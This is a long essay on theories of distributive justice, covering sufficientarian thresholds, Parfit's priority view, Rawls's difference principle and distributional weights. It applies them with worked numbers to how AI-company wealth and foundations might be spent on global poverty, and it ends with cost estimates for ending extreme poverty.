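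The last condition is less harmless than it sounds. Suppose the line is 0.7, and Ann has 0.9 and Ben 0.2 in one outcome, while Ann has 0.3 and Ben 0.6 in another. Counting favors the first, because only there is someone above the line. If Ann's level rises to 1 in the first outcome and to 0.95 in the second, the condition requires the first to remain at least as good, so Ann's extra 0.05 has to make up for Ben having 0.2 instead of 0.6. Alcantud and colleagues don't defend counting as a complete theory of justice. They say that anyone who finds one of the conditions unacceptable has to reject the rule.

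They also show that counting the people who have enough violates the Pigou–Dalton principle, a standard test in the study of inequality. Under this principle, a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one doesn't make things worse if the giver doesn't end up the poorer of the two. Suppose $1,100 is enough, and someone with $1,200 gives $200 to someone with $300. They end up with $1,000 and $500, so the number of people with enough falls by one. But the total shortfall drops from $800 to $700, so the transfer is an improvement under the other rule.

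Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, reach the same counting rule without including a threshold in any of their conditions. They assume separability, symmetry (it makes no difference who has which life) and a condition they call sufficientarian judgment. Under this last condition, if everyone has the same and a change in Alice's situation would make society worse, then no change in Bob's situation can make society better.

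Their proof can be illustrated with three levels of life: hungry, fed and comfortable. Everyone is fed, and then Alice goes hungry, which is worse. By sufficientarian judgment, making Bob comfortable doesn't help. By separability, whether Bob's comfort is an improvement can't depend on Alice's situation, so making him comfortable wouldn't help if she were fed either. Being comfortable therefore ranks no higher than being fed. The same argument works for any three levels, so society can recognize only two, enough and not enough, and can only count how many people have enough.

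This result is awkward for anyone drawn to the doctrine out of sympathy for the poorest. Together with two conditions that most people would accept, sufficientarian judgment produces the rule that passes over the people on $300, even though it seems to be an extreme form of that sympathy, since no gain for Bob can make up for Alice's loss. Adding up shortfalls avoids this by dropping sufficientarian judgment and letting a gain for Bob offset Alice's loss if both are below the line. The proof also doesn't determine where the line is, so a society could satisfy every condition with a line at $300 or at $3 million.

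Casal and Huseby both reject headcounts as a guide to policy. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, 2026) offers alternatives that measure shortfalls in steps instead of dollars. Each person has a level on several scales, such as health and schooling, and their shortfall is the number of steps to the nearest combination of levels that counts as enough. There can be several such combinations, so a person with less schooling could still have enough if their health were better. One rule minimizes the average shortfall, which for a fixed population is the same as minimizing the total. Another reduces the largest shortfall first, so in the dollar example it would give $200 each to the people on $300.

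### Inequality above the line

Casal's main objection to the negative thesis uses the example of a hospital where every patient already has enough medicine, food and comfort. A donor then provides spare rooms for visitors, delicious meals and the best of world cinema, and the administrators arbitrarily give all of it to a few patients. This seems unfair, even though every patient has enough. The hospital is a good model for the AI windfall in a rich country, where, once everyone had enough, a foundation's board could give the rest to its friends' projects.

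Some sufficientarians accept the result. David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen think that indifference is reasonable once people are free from duress. Philipp Kanschik argues that a sufficientarian can still support progressive taxes, presumably because the state needs revenue. These replies don't quite answer Casal's point, since the administrators' choice looks unfair whatever the patients' condition and however the state raises its money. Nielsen has also suggested setting the threshold so high that anyone who reaches it has no remaining claims of justice. That makes the negative thesis true by definition, but it can then no longer be used to decide when to stop redistributing.

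Casal objects that the doctrine demands too little above the line, but Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that it can also demand too much. On Crisp's view, small benefits to well-off people have no weight against relieving serious suffering. Each of these benefits is easy to give up, but together they make up most of what makes life better than merely sufficient. Rare diseases and accidents will always keep some people below the line, and doctors can nearly always do a little more for them at great expense. If those people have absolute priority, nothing will ever be left to raise anyone above the line.

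### Jumps at the line

Casal also finds it strange that people who reach the line "suddenly plummet from having absolute priority to no priority whatsoever". On a strict reading, someone on $1,099 has a stronger claim than everyone above $1,100 put together, but would have no claim at all with two dollars more. Richard Arneson objects that a small change in the facts shouldn't make a large difference to what people ought to do. He adds that most things a sufficientarian might care about, such as the ability to run one's own life, come in degrees, so any particular line is arbitrary.

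One reply is that some lines are real, such as the point at which a person has enough food to stay healthy. There may be such a line for calories, but it is hard to believe there is one for income. Timmer replies that John Rawls's theory has the same feature, because it gives basic liberties absolute priority over fairness in the distribution of income. This shows that sufficientarians are not alone in holding such a rule, though Rawls's critics attacked him for exactly that rule. Yitzhak Benbaji proposes several lines, with priority falling at each one, so that each drop is smaller.

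Timmer's better suggestion is to treat the line as a political decision. Laws set a voting age even though people don't all gain good judgment at the same age, and a country could likewise choose its minimum by a fair democratic procedure. Basili and colleagues show that voters need not gain by exaggerating in such a vote. Suppose five voters want lines of $800, $1,100, $1,500, $2,500 and $8,000. Majority voting would settle on the middle one, $1,500. If the last voter asked for $80,000 instead, the result would be the same, whereas an average would rise sharply. Their proof assumes that each voter likes a line less the further it is from their favorite.

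In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields, 2012), Liam Shields replaces the negative thesis with what he calls the shift thesis. On this view, there are weighty reasons to secure enough for people, and once they have enough, the reasons for benefiting them further change in nature but don't end. Suppose the importance of an extra dollar falls by one point for each $100 of income below the line and by a tenth of a point for each $100 above it. Someone on $1,099 and someone on $1,101 then have almost equal claims, because crossing the line changes only how quickly claims weaken as people get richer.

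The kind of reason can also change once people have enough. In schooling, a sufficientarian might first want every child to learn to read, because reading is good for a child however well other children read. Once every child can read, the sufficientarian may care about equality, because rich parents could otherwise buy their children an advantage in the competition for jobs.

Shields's version answers both of Casal's objections, but it is less definite. Some reason to help remains at every income, and the theory doesn't specify how strong it is. If the weight on benefits declines at nearly the same rate above and below the line, the view is hard to tell apart from prioritarianism. *Why not More Equality?* describes Shields as agnostic about inequality above the line rather than indifferent to it, and suggests that an agnostic might have practical reasons to address insufficiency first. A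 foundation could do this without resolving the philosophical dispute.

### When the money exceeds the cost

If the million people in the example were the only ones in the world below the line, bringing them all up to $1,100 would cost $500 million in the first year and about as much in every later year, unless their own incomes rose. A fund that paid out 5 percent of its assets a year would need $10 billion to cover this indefinitely. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund was worth $70 billion at the offer price, which would leave $60 billion. The real cost is far larger, since hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty, but the question of what to do with the remainder is the same.

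Under Frankfurt's doctrine, the $60 billion could go to medical research, a concert hall or a larger dividend for shareholders, and none of these would be distributively unjust. Crisp says compassion has no implications above the threshold, but he finds it plausible that we should do the most good in total there, counting everyone's benefits equally. On that view, the money might well go to curing a disease that mostly affects people in rich countries. Shields would still see reasons to help people who had just crossed the threshold.

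With several lines, as in Benbaji's view, the poor would keep receiving money after they reached the first one. The World Bank has a line of $8.30 a day for upper-middle-income countries, or about $3,000 a year. Bringing the same million people from $1,100 to that level would cost another $1.9 billion a year, which would take $38 billion more of the fund and leave $22 billion. Nothing might be left if the line were set at contentment, or if the fund had to help people like Widerquist's patients, whom no treatment can bring up to the line.

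Some sufficientarians could also support a cap on what the founders keep. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues that people who accept a lower threshold have positive reasons to accept an upper limit too, although the negative thesis seems to rule one out.

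## What does it mean to give priority to the worse off?

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and that this is true at every level rather than only below some threshold. A gain for someone on $300 a year counts for more than an equal gain for someone on $900, which counts for more than an equal gain for someone on $50,000.

In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit called the idea of giving priority to the worse off the Priority View. He began with a case from Thomas Nagel, in which a parent has a healthy child and a child with a painful disability. The parent can move either to a city where the disabled child would get special treatment or to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit puts the healthy child's wellbeing at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's at 10 and 9. Utilitarians,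 who want the largest sum of wellbeing, choose the suburb, because its total is 34 and the city's is 30. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child and called that an egalitarian decision.

Parfit suspected that the urgency of helping a disabled child had little to do with equality, since helping would be just as urgent if the child had no healthy sibling. Similarly, people high on a mountain would find it hard to breathe even if no one were lower down. Prioritarians care about how badly off a person is, not about the gap between that person and others.

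The two concerns lead to different judgments when a fortune disappears. Suppose the founder's $500 million in shares becomes worthless and nobody else gains. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that this is an improvement in one respect. Parfit called this the levelling down objection and thought it forceful, though not decisive. For a prioritarian, the loss is not an improvement in any respect. Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, take the egalitarian side and accept that the loss is an improvement in one respect, because they think it unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own.

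### The formula

If $w_i$ is the wellbeing of person $i$, prioritarians rank outcomes by

$$V=\sum_i g(w_i),$$

where $g$ always rises with wellbeing but rises more and more slowly, which mathematicians call strictly concave. If $g$ were a straight line, $V$ would rank outcomes as a utilitarian does. The square root is a simple concave choice. Raising someone from 9 to 16 adds 1 to the total, because the square root goes from 3 to 4. Someone at 16 has to reach 25 to add the same amount, a gain of 9 units instead of 7.

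The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives a reason to use this form. If only people's wellbeing matters, and not who has it, then prioritarian rankings are the only ones that satisfy three conditions. Two of them, separability and the Pigou–Dalton principle, appeared earlier with the sufficientarian axioms, though Pigou–Dalton here concerns transfers of wellbeing instead of money. The third is continuity, which means that a tiny change in people's wellbeing can't overturn a clear verdict. Utilitarianism fails Pigou–Dalton because moving a unit of wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one leaves the sum unchanged. Sufficientarian views that give absolute priority to people below a line fail continuity, which is a formal version of Casal's complaint that people who cross the line suddenly lose their claim.

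The formula leaves open what it means to be worse off. The encyclopedia entry uses wellbeing over a whole life, while other accounts look at how a person is doing now. If only present income counts, the German translator whose income AI cut from $60,000 to $25,000 has the same claim as a cleaner who has always earned $25,000, but the cleaner is worse off over their whole lives. Parfit also considered giving priority to urgent needs, so that relieving a rich person's painful illness might come before seaside holidays for the poor, even if everyone involved would value the holidays more. He didn't think this absurd but set it aside as a different view.

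Parfit's lecture also bears on the windfall itself. He imagines resources that fall from the sky like manna, more on some people than on others, and writes that "the fact that the manna fell on you does not make it yours". He then extends the thought to people who work equally hard on unequal land, and to people born with unequal talents. But he doesn't take this to settle who should receive the resources. If the founder has no special claim to the $300 million of rent, the founder can't object on principle to sharing it, but utilitarians and egalitarians could still divide it quite differently.

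### Dividing the $100 million again

Part of the case for giving to the poor does not depend on giving priority to the worse off. A dollar usually adds more to a poor person's wellbeing than to a rich person's, and utilitarians accept this too. Parfit compared this idea with the priority view: "Just as resources have diminishing marginal utility, so utility has diminishing marginal moral importance." The claim about moral importance is part of the priority view and has no exceptions, whereas the claim about resources is an empirical generalization that does have them. A free AI tutor, for example, may do more for a family with electricity and a phone than for a poorer family with neither.

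In the earlier example, a donor has $100 million, enough to give $200 each to 500,000 people on $900 a year or to 500,000 people on $300. Suppose there is also a third group of 500,000 people on $50,000, and that wellbeing equals ln(income/$100), so equal percentage rises in income are equally good. This assumption is fairly standard, and the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that reported life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, both within and between countries.

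If well-being rises with the logarithm of money, a $200 gift that takes a person from $300 to $500 raises their well-being by 0.511 (from $\ln 3 = 1.099$ to $\ln 5 = 1.609$). The same gift raises the well-being of a person who goes from $900 to $1,100 by 0.201 (from $\ln 9 = 2.197$ to $\ln 11 = 2.398$). The gift therefore does about 2.5 times as much good for the poorer group, even before we give extra weight to benefits for the worse off.

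We can add priority by taking the square root of each level of wellbeing. The poorer person's result goes from 1.048 to 1.269, a gain of 0.220, and the richer person's goes from 1.482 to 1.549, a gain of 0.066. The ratio of the two gains rises to about 3.3.

| Income before and after | Gain in wellbeing | Gain in its square root |
|---|---|---|
| $300 to $500 | 0.511 | 0.220 |
| $900 to $1,100 | 0.201 | 0.066 |
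| $50,000 to $50,200 | 0.0040 | 0.0008 |

The gift does 128 times as much good for people on $300 as for people on $50,000 in the utilitarian column, and 275 times as much in the prioritarian one. So most of the case for sending AI money to very poor people comes from the diminishing value of money. Giving priority to the worse off roughly doubles the ratio, but a donor who rejects prioritarianism would still have ample reason to help the group on $300 first.

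Priority makes more difference when a donor gives something other than money. Suppose a new drug relieves the same small amount of suffering for whoever takes it. Utilitarians have no preference between treating a patient on $300 and treating one on $50,000, but with the square root, relief for the poorer patient counts about 2.4 times as much. This matters for a foundation that funds medical research, because many of the benefits of that research don't depend on what an extra dollar is worth to the patient.

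The calculation also has a weak spot in its assumption that wellbeing is zero at an income of $100 a year. Otsuka and Voorhoeve define zero as a life that is neither better nor worse for the person than never having existed, and nobody can confidently measure the income at which a life reaches that level. The choice of $100 doesn't affect the 2.5, because it cancels out when one logarithm is subtracted from another, but it does affect the 3.3. That ratio would be 4.0 if the zero were at $200 a year and 2.9 if it were at $10.

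A more awkward problem is that a utilitarian who thinks wellbeing itself is the square root of the logarithm would also arrive at 3.3 and divide the money in the same way. Some critics doubt that there is a real difference between a benefit being larger for a person and its adding more to the value of the outcome. Parfit replied in 2012 that egalitarians need the same distinction, since they also prefer smaller benefits for the worse off in some cases. That is a fair point against egalitarians, but it gives a utilitarian no reason to accept the distinction.

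### Rawls and the worst-off group

The best-known rule of this kind is the difference principle, from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It allows inequalities in income and wealth only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls argued that people would choose this principle if they didn't know what position they would have in society, but only after securing equal basic liberties and then fair equality of opportunity.

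In the earlier example, a 60 percent tax on the founder's shares raised the most revenue, since any higher rate would have stopped the founder from starting the company. If the revenue goes to the worst off, 60 percent is the right rate under the difference principle. The founder may keep the other $200 million only because a higher tax would have raised nothing for the poorest. On this view, neither effort nor risk gives the founder a separate claim to the money.

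Parfit describes the difference principle as an extreme version of the Priority View that gives absolute priority to the worst off. He qualifies this by noting that the principle applies to a society's main institutions, not to each separate decision, and that it ranks below the liberties and equal opportunity. It also concerns a typical member of the worst-off group, not whichever individual is worst off.

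Parfit also found that Rawls wavered about changes that make some people better off without helping or harming the worst-off group. Different passages in Rawls imply that such a change makes things worse, makes no difference, or makes things better. Parfit thought the last was Rawls's real view. The question matters for AI because products that mainly help professionals may leave the poorest people no better or worse off.

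Absolute priority for the worst off seems harsh when a tiny gain for them rules out a much larger gain for others. Suppose reaching people on $300 is so expensive that $100 million would raise their incomes by only one dollar each, while the same money would give $200 to each person on $900. If the difference principle covered this choice, it would require choosing the one-dollar gains. Rawls's defenders can reply that he meant the principle for taxes, property law and the like, where the incomes of different groups tend to move together. But a donor who uses it to divide a fund has to deal with cases where incomes don't move together.

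Iason Gabriel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, applies Rawls's principles to AI itself in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He notes that AI systems already help decide who gets welfare payments, loans and bail. These decisions belong to what Rawls called the basic structure, the main institutions that shape people's chances in life. So Gabriel argues that an AI system with such a role should make the worst off at least as well off as any other design would.

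Suppose a welfare office can choose among three systems for checking claims. The first saves the most money but wrongly rejects 5 percent of the poorest applicants. The second wrongly rejects 2 percent, and the third rejects 1 percent but costs the most to run. The office's old error rate was 4 percent, so the second system would already be an improvement. On Gabriel's view, the office should still choose the third, unless its cost would leave less money for claimants and make them worse off overall.

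Gabriel also argues that it isn't enough for private companies to innovate and for society to redistribute the proceeds afterwards. Rawls counted the social conditions of self-respect among the goods that institutions distribute, and a later payment doesn't restore the self-respect of someone a system has treated as a suspect. On this view, a developer could give away most of its shares and still have contributed to injustice through how institutions use its models. The standard is hard to apply because nobody can compare a system with every alternative design, but an office could at least be required to compare the available ones.

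### Where the views disagree

For most choices about cash, these theories favor the same option. They differ when it is much cheaper to help people who are somewhat better off. Suppose the $100 million could instead pay for a crop forecasting service. It would raise the income of each person on $900 by $750, because they own land and phones, but would not help the people on $300, who have neither. The table compares this option with several others. Crisp's view uses the square root below a line of $1,100 and total wellbeing above it. The headcount rule counts only how many people reach the line. The last column extends Rawls's principle to individuals by helping the worst off first and then the next worst off. Rawls did not propose this for gifts.

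| Choice | Utilitarian | Prioritarian (square root) | Sufficientarian: Crisp | Sufficientarian: headcount | Rawlsian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 each to 500,000 people on $300, or to 500,000 on $900 | People on $300 | People on $300 | People on $300 | People on $900 | People on $300 |
| $200 each to 500,000 people on $300, or $800 each to a quarter of them | $200 each | $200 each | $200 each | $800 each | $200 each |
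| $200 each to people on $300, or forecasts worth $750 each to people on $900 | Forecasts | Cash | Cash | Forecasts | Cash |
| The same, with forecasts worth $2,000 each | Forecasts | Forecasts | Cash | Forecasts | Cash |
| $200 to one person on $300, or $1 each to 100,000 people on $50,000 | The many | The many | The one | Neither | The one |
| Nobody below the line: $200 each to people on $1,500 or on $50,000 | People on $1,500 | People on $1,500 | People on $1,500 | Neither | People on $1,500 |

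A utilitarian prefers the forecasts to cash for the poorest only if they are worth more than $600 a person, and this prioritarian only if they are worth more than about $920. On Crisp's view and the Rawlsian one, no amount is enough. Prioritarianism therefore falls between utilitarianism and these two views, and a donor who finds both extremes implausible has some reason to hold it. But how far its threshold is above the utilitarian one depends entirely on the weights.

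### How much priority?

Parfit did not say how much extra weight the worse off should get and thought people would have to use their judgment. Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, describe the range. The view becomes utilitarianism if the worse off get no extra weight, and something like Rawls's rule if they get infinite weight. Under that rule, no gain to the better off can justify even the smallest loss to the worse off.

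Parfit's own figures show how much depends on this. With the square root, his version of Nagel's case favors the suburb by 8.00 to 7.63, the opposite of what Nagel wanted. Even the logarithm of wellbeing, which is more sharply curved, favors the suburb. The healthy child gains 5 units there and the disabled child loses only 1, so a unit for the disabled child has to count more than five times as much to reverse the result. The function $-1/w$ is just steep enough. Applied to the $100 million, it would make the gift to people on $300 worth 7.6 times as much as the gift to people on $900, instead of 3.3 times. Parfit warned that his numbers suggest more precision than such comparisons have, so it would be unwise to derive a function from them.

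Small judgments can also have large consequences. In a talk on global priorities, Orri Stefánsson raises the difficulty that accepting one modest comparison commits a prioritarian to others (Stefánsson, in *Should welfare equality be a global priority?*). A simple example reproduces the problem. Suppose two people are equally well off, and a prioritarian thinks it would be worse if one of them lost 1 unit of wellbeing and the other gained 1.1. If the prioritarian would say the same at every level of wellbeing, the weight on an extra unit has to fall by at least an eleventh for every 2.1 units a person rises. Weights that fall this fast limit the total value of further gains, so even an unlimited gain counts for no more than about 23 units weighted as they are at the starting level. A loss of 17 units to one person therefore outweighs any gain to the other, however large.

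The square root avoids this because it allows the small trade for anyone above about 5.5 units. A prioritarian similarly has to allow small sacrifices by well-off people for slightly larger gains to others who are equally well off. That seems acceptable, but it means nobody can choose the weights from a single intuition about a small case.

The uncertainty matters little for the gifts of cash. Every concave function favors the people on $300 over the people on $900, and the weights only affect by how much. For the forecasts, the outcome depends on the weights, because one group is worse off and the other would gain more.

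### Many small benefits

Prioritarians add up benefits, so enough tiny gains to comfortable people can outweigh a serious gain to someone in poverty. In the table, giving a dollar each to 100,000 people on $50,000 outweighs giving $200 to one person on $300. About 55,000 people are enough under the square-root weighting, compared with about 26,000 under utilitarianism.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a worker, Jones, who has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. To rescue him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks it should do so however many people are watching. A prioritarian can give Jones's pain great weight, but as long as that weight is finite, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there.

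One response is to compare claims one at a time and satisfy the strongest. We should then help Jones, since no viewer's claim comes near his. But this rule would have us save one person from dying before saving a million from losing both legs, which is hard to accept. Alex Voorhoeve has proposed a compromise in which weaker claims add up only if each is serious enough to compete with the strongest. Someone then has to decide how serious that is, which brings back the kind of threshold that prioritarians hoped to avoid.

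The objection has less force against a donor with a fixed sum, because the $100,000 needed for the one-dollar gifts in the table could instead raise 500 people from $300 to $500. It has more force for software, which costs little to copy. If an improvement to a chatbot is worth $1 a year to each of 300 million people on $50,000, its total value on the square-root scale equals that of raising about 5,500 people from $300 to $500. A company choosing between the improvement and an equally costly program for a few thousand very poor people would have to decide whether such small gains should be added up at all.

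### One person with two possible futures

The most discussed objection to prioritarianism concerns choices that affect only one person. Otsuka and Voorhoeve raise it in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009), and their later chapter gives a version with numbers. A parent is deciding where to live with two children, Ann, who is healthy, and Ben, who will soon be disabled. In the city, Ann's lifetime wellbeing would be 60 and Ben's 39. In the suburb, Ann's would be 70 and Ben's 30. Most people side with Ben and favor the city, as does a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of the children's wellbeing.

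Now suppose the parent has only one child, Cathy, who has an even chance of becoming disabled. If she does, her wellbeing will be 39 in the city or 30 in the suburb, and if she doesn't, it will be 60 or 70. Her expected wellbeing is 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb, so the suburb is better for her in expectation. The square roots average 6.995 in the city and 6.922 in the suburb. A prioritarian who weighs outcomes therefore chooses the city, against the interests of the only person the choice affects.

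Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this leaves out an important difference. If the parent moves Cathy to the suburb and she becomes disabled, the parent can honestly tell her that it was the best choice for her, given what anyone knew. The parent can't say that to Ben, because the suburb was never going to benefit him. One person can reasonably trade a risk in one possible future for a gain in another, but Ann's gain doesn't make up for Ben's loss.

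*Another Defence of the Priority View* (Parfit 2012) replies to Otsuka and Voorhoeve with a case about two strangers, Tom and Ted. One has a well-being level of 10 and the other 80, but nobody knows which is which. A donor can either raise the worse-off one from 10 to 20 or raise the better-off one from 80 to 91. Tom and Ted each have an even chance of being the worse-off one, so the second option gives both of them a larger expected benefit. Even so, Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that the donor should help whoever is worse off.

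Then Parfit removes Ted. Tom is now equally likely to be at 10 or 80, and the donor has the same options. If Tom turns out to be badly off and the donor bet on the other possibility, he has the same complaint as before. Parfit concludes that the donor should help Tom in the worse case here too. This is a good reply, but it still seems to matter that Tom himself might have preferred the other bet.

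Agmon and Hitchens explain that remaining doubt by appealing to autonomy. A prioritarian can also care about respecting people's choices. Someone deciding for Cathy alone can do what she would choose for herself, but no single choice would respect both Ann and Ben. Otsuka and Voorhoeve had tried to block this reply by supposing that the child is too young to have informed preferences. Agmon and Hitchens argue that, without any preferences, Otsuka and Voorhoeve can compare the child's possible futures only by assuming that certain things are good for everyone, whether or not a person wants them. Prioritarians who reject that theory of wellbeing can dismiss the example.

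This reply also suggests that the objection is more of a worry for services than for cash. A fund that hands out cash leaves recipients to choose their own risks, while a fund that builds a clinic or pays for job training has chosen for them.

### Prospects or outcomes

Prioritarians can also avoid this problem by applying the weights to each person's prospects, or expected wellbeing, instead of to the final results. Cathy then goes to the suburb, because her expected wellbeing is 50 there and 49.5 in the city. But this causes trouble when one person's good luck is another's bad luck. Suppose a parent has two children, Frank and Gwyneth, exactly one of whom will become disabled, with equal chances for each. The suburb offers each child 50 on average and the city 49.5. Someone who weighs prospects chooses the suburb, knowing that it will leave one child at 30 and the other at 70.

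Workers facing AI may be in a similar position before anyone knows whose jobs will go. If each can expect to gain on average, a prioritarian who judges policies by people's prospects may accept one that does nothing for the losers. A prioritarian who judges by outcomes will focus on the people who end up unemployed, and voters who lose their jobs will probably judge the policy that way too.

In 2012 Parfit suggested giving weight to both prospects and outcomes, but did not settle how to balance them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve call this view the most plausible version of prioritarianism, though they think it still sometimes goes against a single person's interests. They prefer a form of egalitarianism that also takes into account how well off people are.

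The problem gets worse when everyone faces the same risk. *A new counterexample to prioritarianism* (Ord, 2015) shows that the view sometimes recommends acts that raise inequality, lower total wellbeing and make everybody's prospects worse. In a related case, the total falls only on average. Suppose two people will either both be at 10 or both be at 90, with equal chances. An insurance scheme would put them at 15 and 25 in the bad case and both at 70 in the good one. It introduces inequality and lowers their expected wellbeing from 50 each to 42.5 and 47.5. The sum of square roots across both people and both cases still favors it, by 25.6 to 25.3. Prioritarians can coherently reply that the scheme is worth having because it helps people when they would otherwise be at 10, although neither person would buy the insurance.

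Other critics want to replace the Priority View. David McCarthy defends the idea behind giving priority to the worse off, but argues that the view itself fails on ethical and conceptual grounds. Buchak's *Relative Priority* proposes giving extra weight to people because they are worse off than others, while denying that inequality is bad in itself. A person on $25,000 would then get more weight in a rich country than in a poor one. For a fund that spends worldwide, this may differ little from Parfit's view, because the people who are worst off in absolute terms are also among the worst off relative to everyone else. Arneson's *Prioritarianism* still faults utilitarianism for having "no special solicitude for the wretched of the Earth", and Parfit's view remains the simplest way to repair that defect.

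### Weights in public decisions

Governments face these questions in practice when they decide which projects to fund. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, officials estimate how much the people affected would pay for the benefits, add up the sums and subtract the costs. A dollar counts the same whoever gets it. Rich people can pay more for the same benefit, so their preferences tend to weigh more.

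Distributional weights correct for this. Officials multiply each group's benefits by

$$\left(\frac{\bar y}{y}\right)^{\eta},$$

where $y$ is the group's income, $\bar y$ is the median income and $\eta$ measures how quickly the value of money falls as people get richer. With $\eta = 1$, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, as in the logarithm above. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising projects, uses 1.3. In 2023 the US government told its agencies they could use weights with an exponent of 1.4, but the Trump administration withdrew that guidance in 2025.

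Suppose a city can build a bus line worth £10 million to households on half the median income, or a motorway junction worth £20 million to households on twice the median. Taxpayers on the median income would pay the £12 million cost of either project. Without weights, only the junction is worth building. With the British exponent, the weights are about 2.46 for the poorer households and 0.41 for the richer ones. The bus line is then worth £24.6 million and the junction £8.1 million, so only the bus line is worth building.

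These weights usually reflect only the diminishing value of money, so a utilitarian could use them too. A prioritarian would want weights that fall faster as income rises. Otsuka and Voorhoeve trace this idea to the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson, who proposed around 1970 that society should value an extra dollar less as a person's income rises, whatever the dollar does for that person's wellbeing.

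Many economists dislike using weights in project decisions. Arnold Harberger warned in 1978 that weights could justify extremely wasteful projects, as long as the benefits went to poor people. With an exponent of 1, a project that took $50 from someone on $50,000 and delivered only $1 to someone on $300 would pass easily. Opponents of weights would rather choose the most productive projects and help the poor through taxes and benefits, which lose less money. That is reasonable inside a country with a working welfare system, but much less convincing for a foundation in San Francisco deciding between Americans and farmers abroad, since no tax system will transfer the gains from one group to the other.

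Such a foundation might compare two drugs that cost the same to develop and would help the same number of people. Patients with incomes of $50,000 would pay $1,000 a year for the first, and patients with incomes of $900 would pay $30 a year for the second. Without weights, the drug for richer patients is worth 33 times as much. With the British exponent, the $30 counts as about $5,600, so the drug for poorer patients is worth more than five times as much. The ranking reverses at any exponent above roughly 0.87, which is lower than either government's figure and the one the logarithm implies.

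## What would meeting basic needs cost, and how fast could the money be spent?

Under most of the principles discussed so far, the first gifts of cash would go to people in extreme poverty. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank in Washington, counts 847 million of them. If AI donors gave these people all of the $37 billion to $100 billion a year that Ransohoff expects them to spend, each person would receive $44 to $118 a year. In practice, some of the money will go to medical research and AI safety.

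### The cost of ending extreme poverty

In CGD's *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively*, Rachel Glennerster and Leah Rosenzweig estimate the cost of two ways to help everyone below the $3 line. The first is a graduation program, which gives a poor family an asset such as livestock, some food or cash, coaching, health education and a way to save. Judging by trials in six countries, this costs about $250 a person over two years, so one round for 847 million people would cost $212 billion. The second is to give people cash every year for as long as they need it, which would cost roughly $500 billion a year.

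The $212 billion estimate depends on the trial costs holding everywhere, including in countries at war, and on one round being enough. One round looks unlikely to be enough. CGD reports that these programs raise consumption by $1.30 to $4.30 for each dollar spent in most settings, so $250 would raise a person's consumption by a total of $325 to $1,075. Someone living on $2 a day is $365 a year short of the poverty line at local prices. Because a dollar buys nearly three times as much in very poor places, that gap is perhaps $130 a year in actual dollars, or $1,300 over ten years. One round would therefore help this person a good deal but wouldn't keep them above the line for a decade.

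CGD gets its cash figure by roughly doubling $268 billion a year, the cost in countries with half the world's poor. This seems to build on the first version of a paper by Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), which covered 23 countries with half the world's poor. The newer version, *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), covers 34 countries with 76 percent of the poor and estimates a cost of $347 billion a year for the $3 poverty line. Scaling that up in proportion to cover all the world's poor gives about $460 billion, so CGD's figure is reasonable.

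Most of this cost comes from not knowing who is poor. Household surveys reach at most about one person in 10,000, and people have a reason to understate their income if it determines what they receive. Sahoo and colleagues therefore predict each household's consumption from things officials can check, such as housing materials, and choose payments that minimize the total shortfall below the poverty line. With this method, cutting poverty to 1 percent in each of the 34 countries would cost $211 billion a year at the World Bank's older line of $2.15 a day, compared with $52 billion with perfect information. They stop at 1 percent because reaching the last few poor households would mean paying almost everybody.

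Their results also make it matter less whether progress is measured by counting the people who reach the line or by adding up shortfalls. Officials can't favor people just below the line very well when they have to guess who those people are, and payments designed to shrink the shortfall lowered the poverty rate at least as cheaply as payments designed to lower the rate itself. The shortfall payments also came within 1 percent of the total wellbeing that a utilitarian could achieve with the same budget, if wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption.

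The estimate leaves out administrative costs, which are probably a small part of the total, and effects on prices and exchange rates, which might be significant. The payments would average 16 percent of a recipient country's economy, compared with 7 percent for foreign aid now. This inflow could push up the local currency and hurt exporters. But the payments may also help local economies grow. Researchers in rural Kenya found that each dollar of cash expanded village economies by about $2.50, although somewhat better-off households gained more from this than the poorest.

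AI philanthropy can't pay for this alone. The OpenAI Foundation's holdings and the pledges from Anthropic and its people total roughly $470 billion, which would cover less than one year of the $500 billion annual cost. Covering that cost permanently would take a $10 trillion fund that spends 5 percent a year. Governments could afford it, though. At the older poverty line, bringing the global poverty rate down to 1 percent would cost $304 billion a year, which is 0.28 percent of world output and about an eighth of what the world spends on alcohol.

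### What $50 billion could buy

CGD also offers a sample allocation of $50 billion among organizations that already work on a large scale, and calls its calculations very rough. It estimates how many people each program would reach by dividing the program's allotment by its cost per person, but only some of those costs include finding people and delivering the service. Costs could fall as programs grow or rise as they reach remote places.

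The allocation also mixes yearly spending with one-time spending, which matters for a plan to spend $50 billion every year. Among the programs that Glennerster and Rosenzweig price individually, the largest are one-time or multi-year efforts:

- $13 billion for graduation programs, which would reach 52 million people in 18 countries where groups already run them
- $4 billion to $5 billion for malaria vaccination by 2030
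- $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion for a catch-up reading program for schoolchildren who can't yet read

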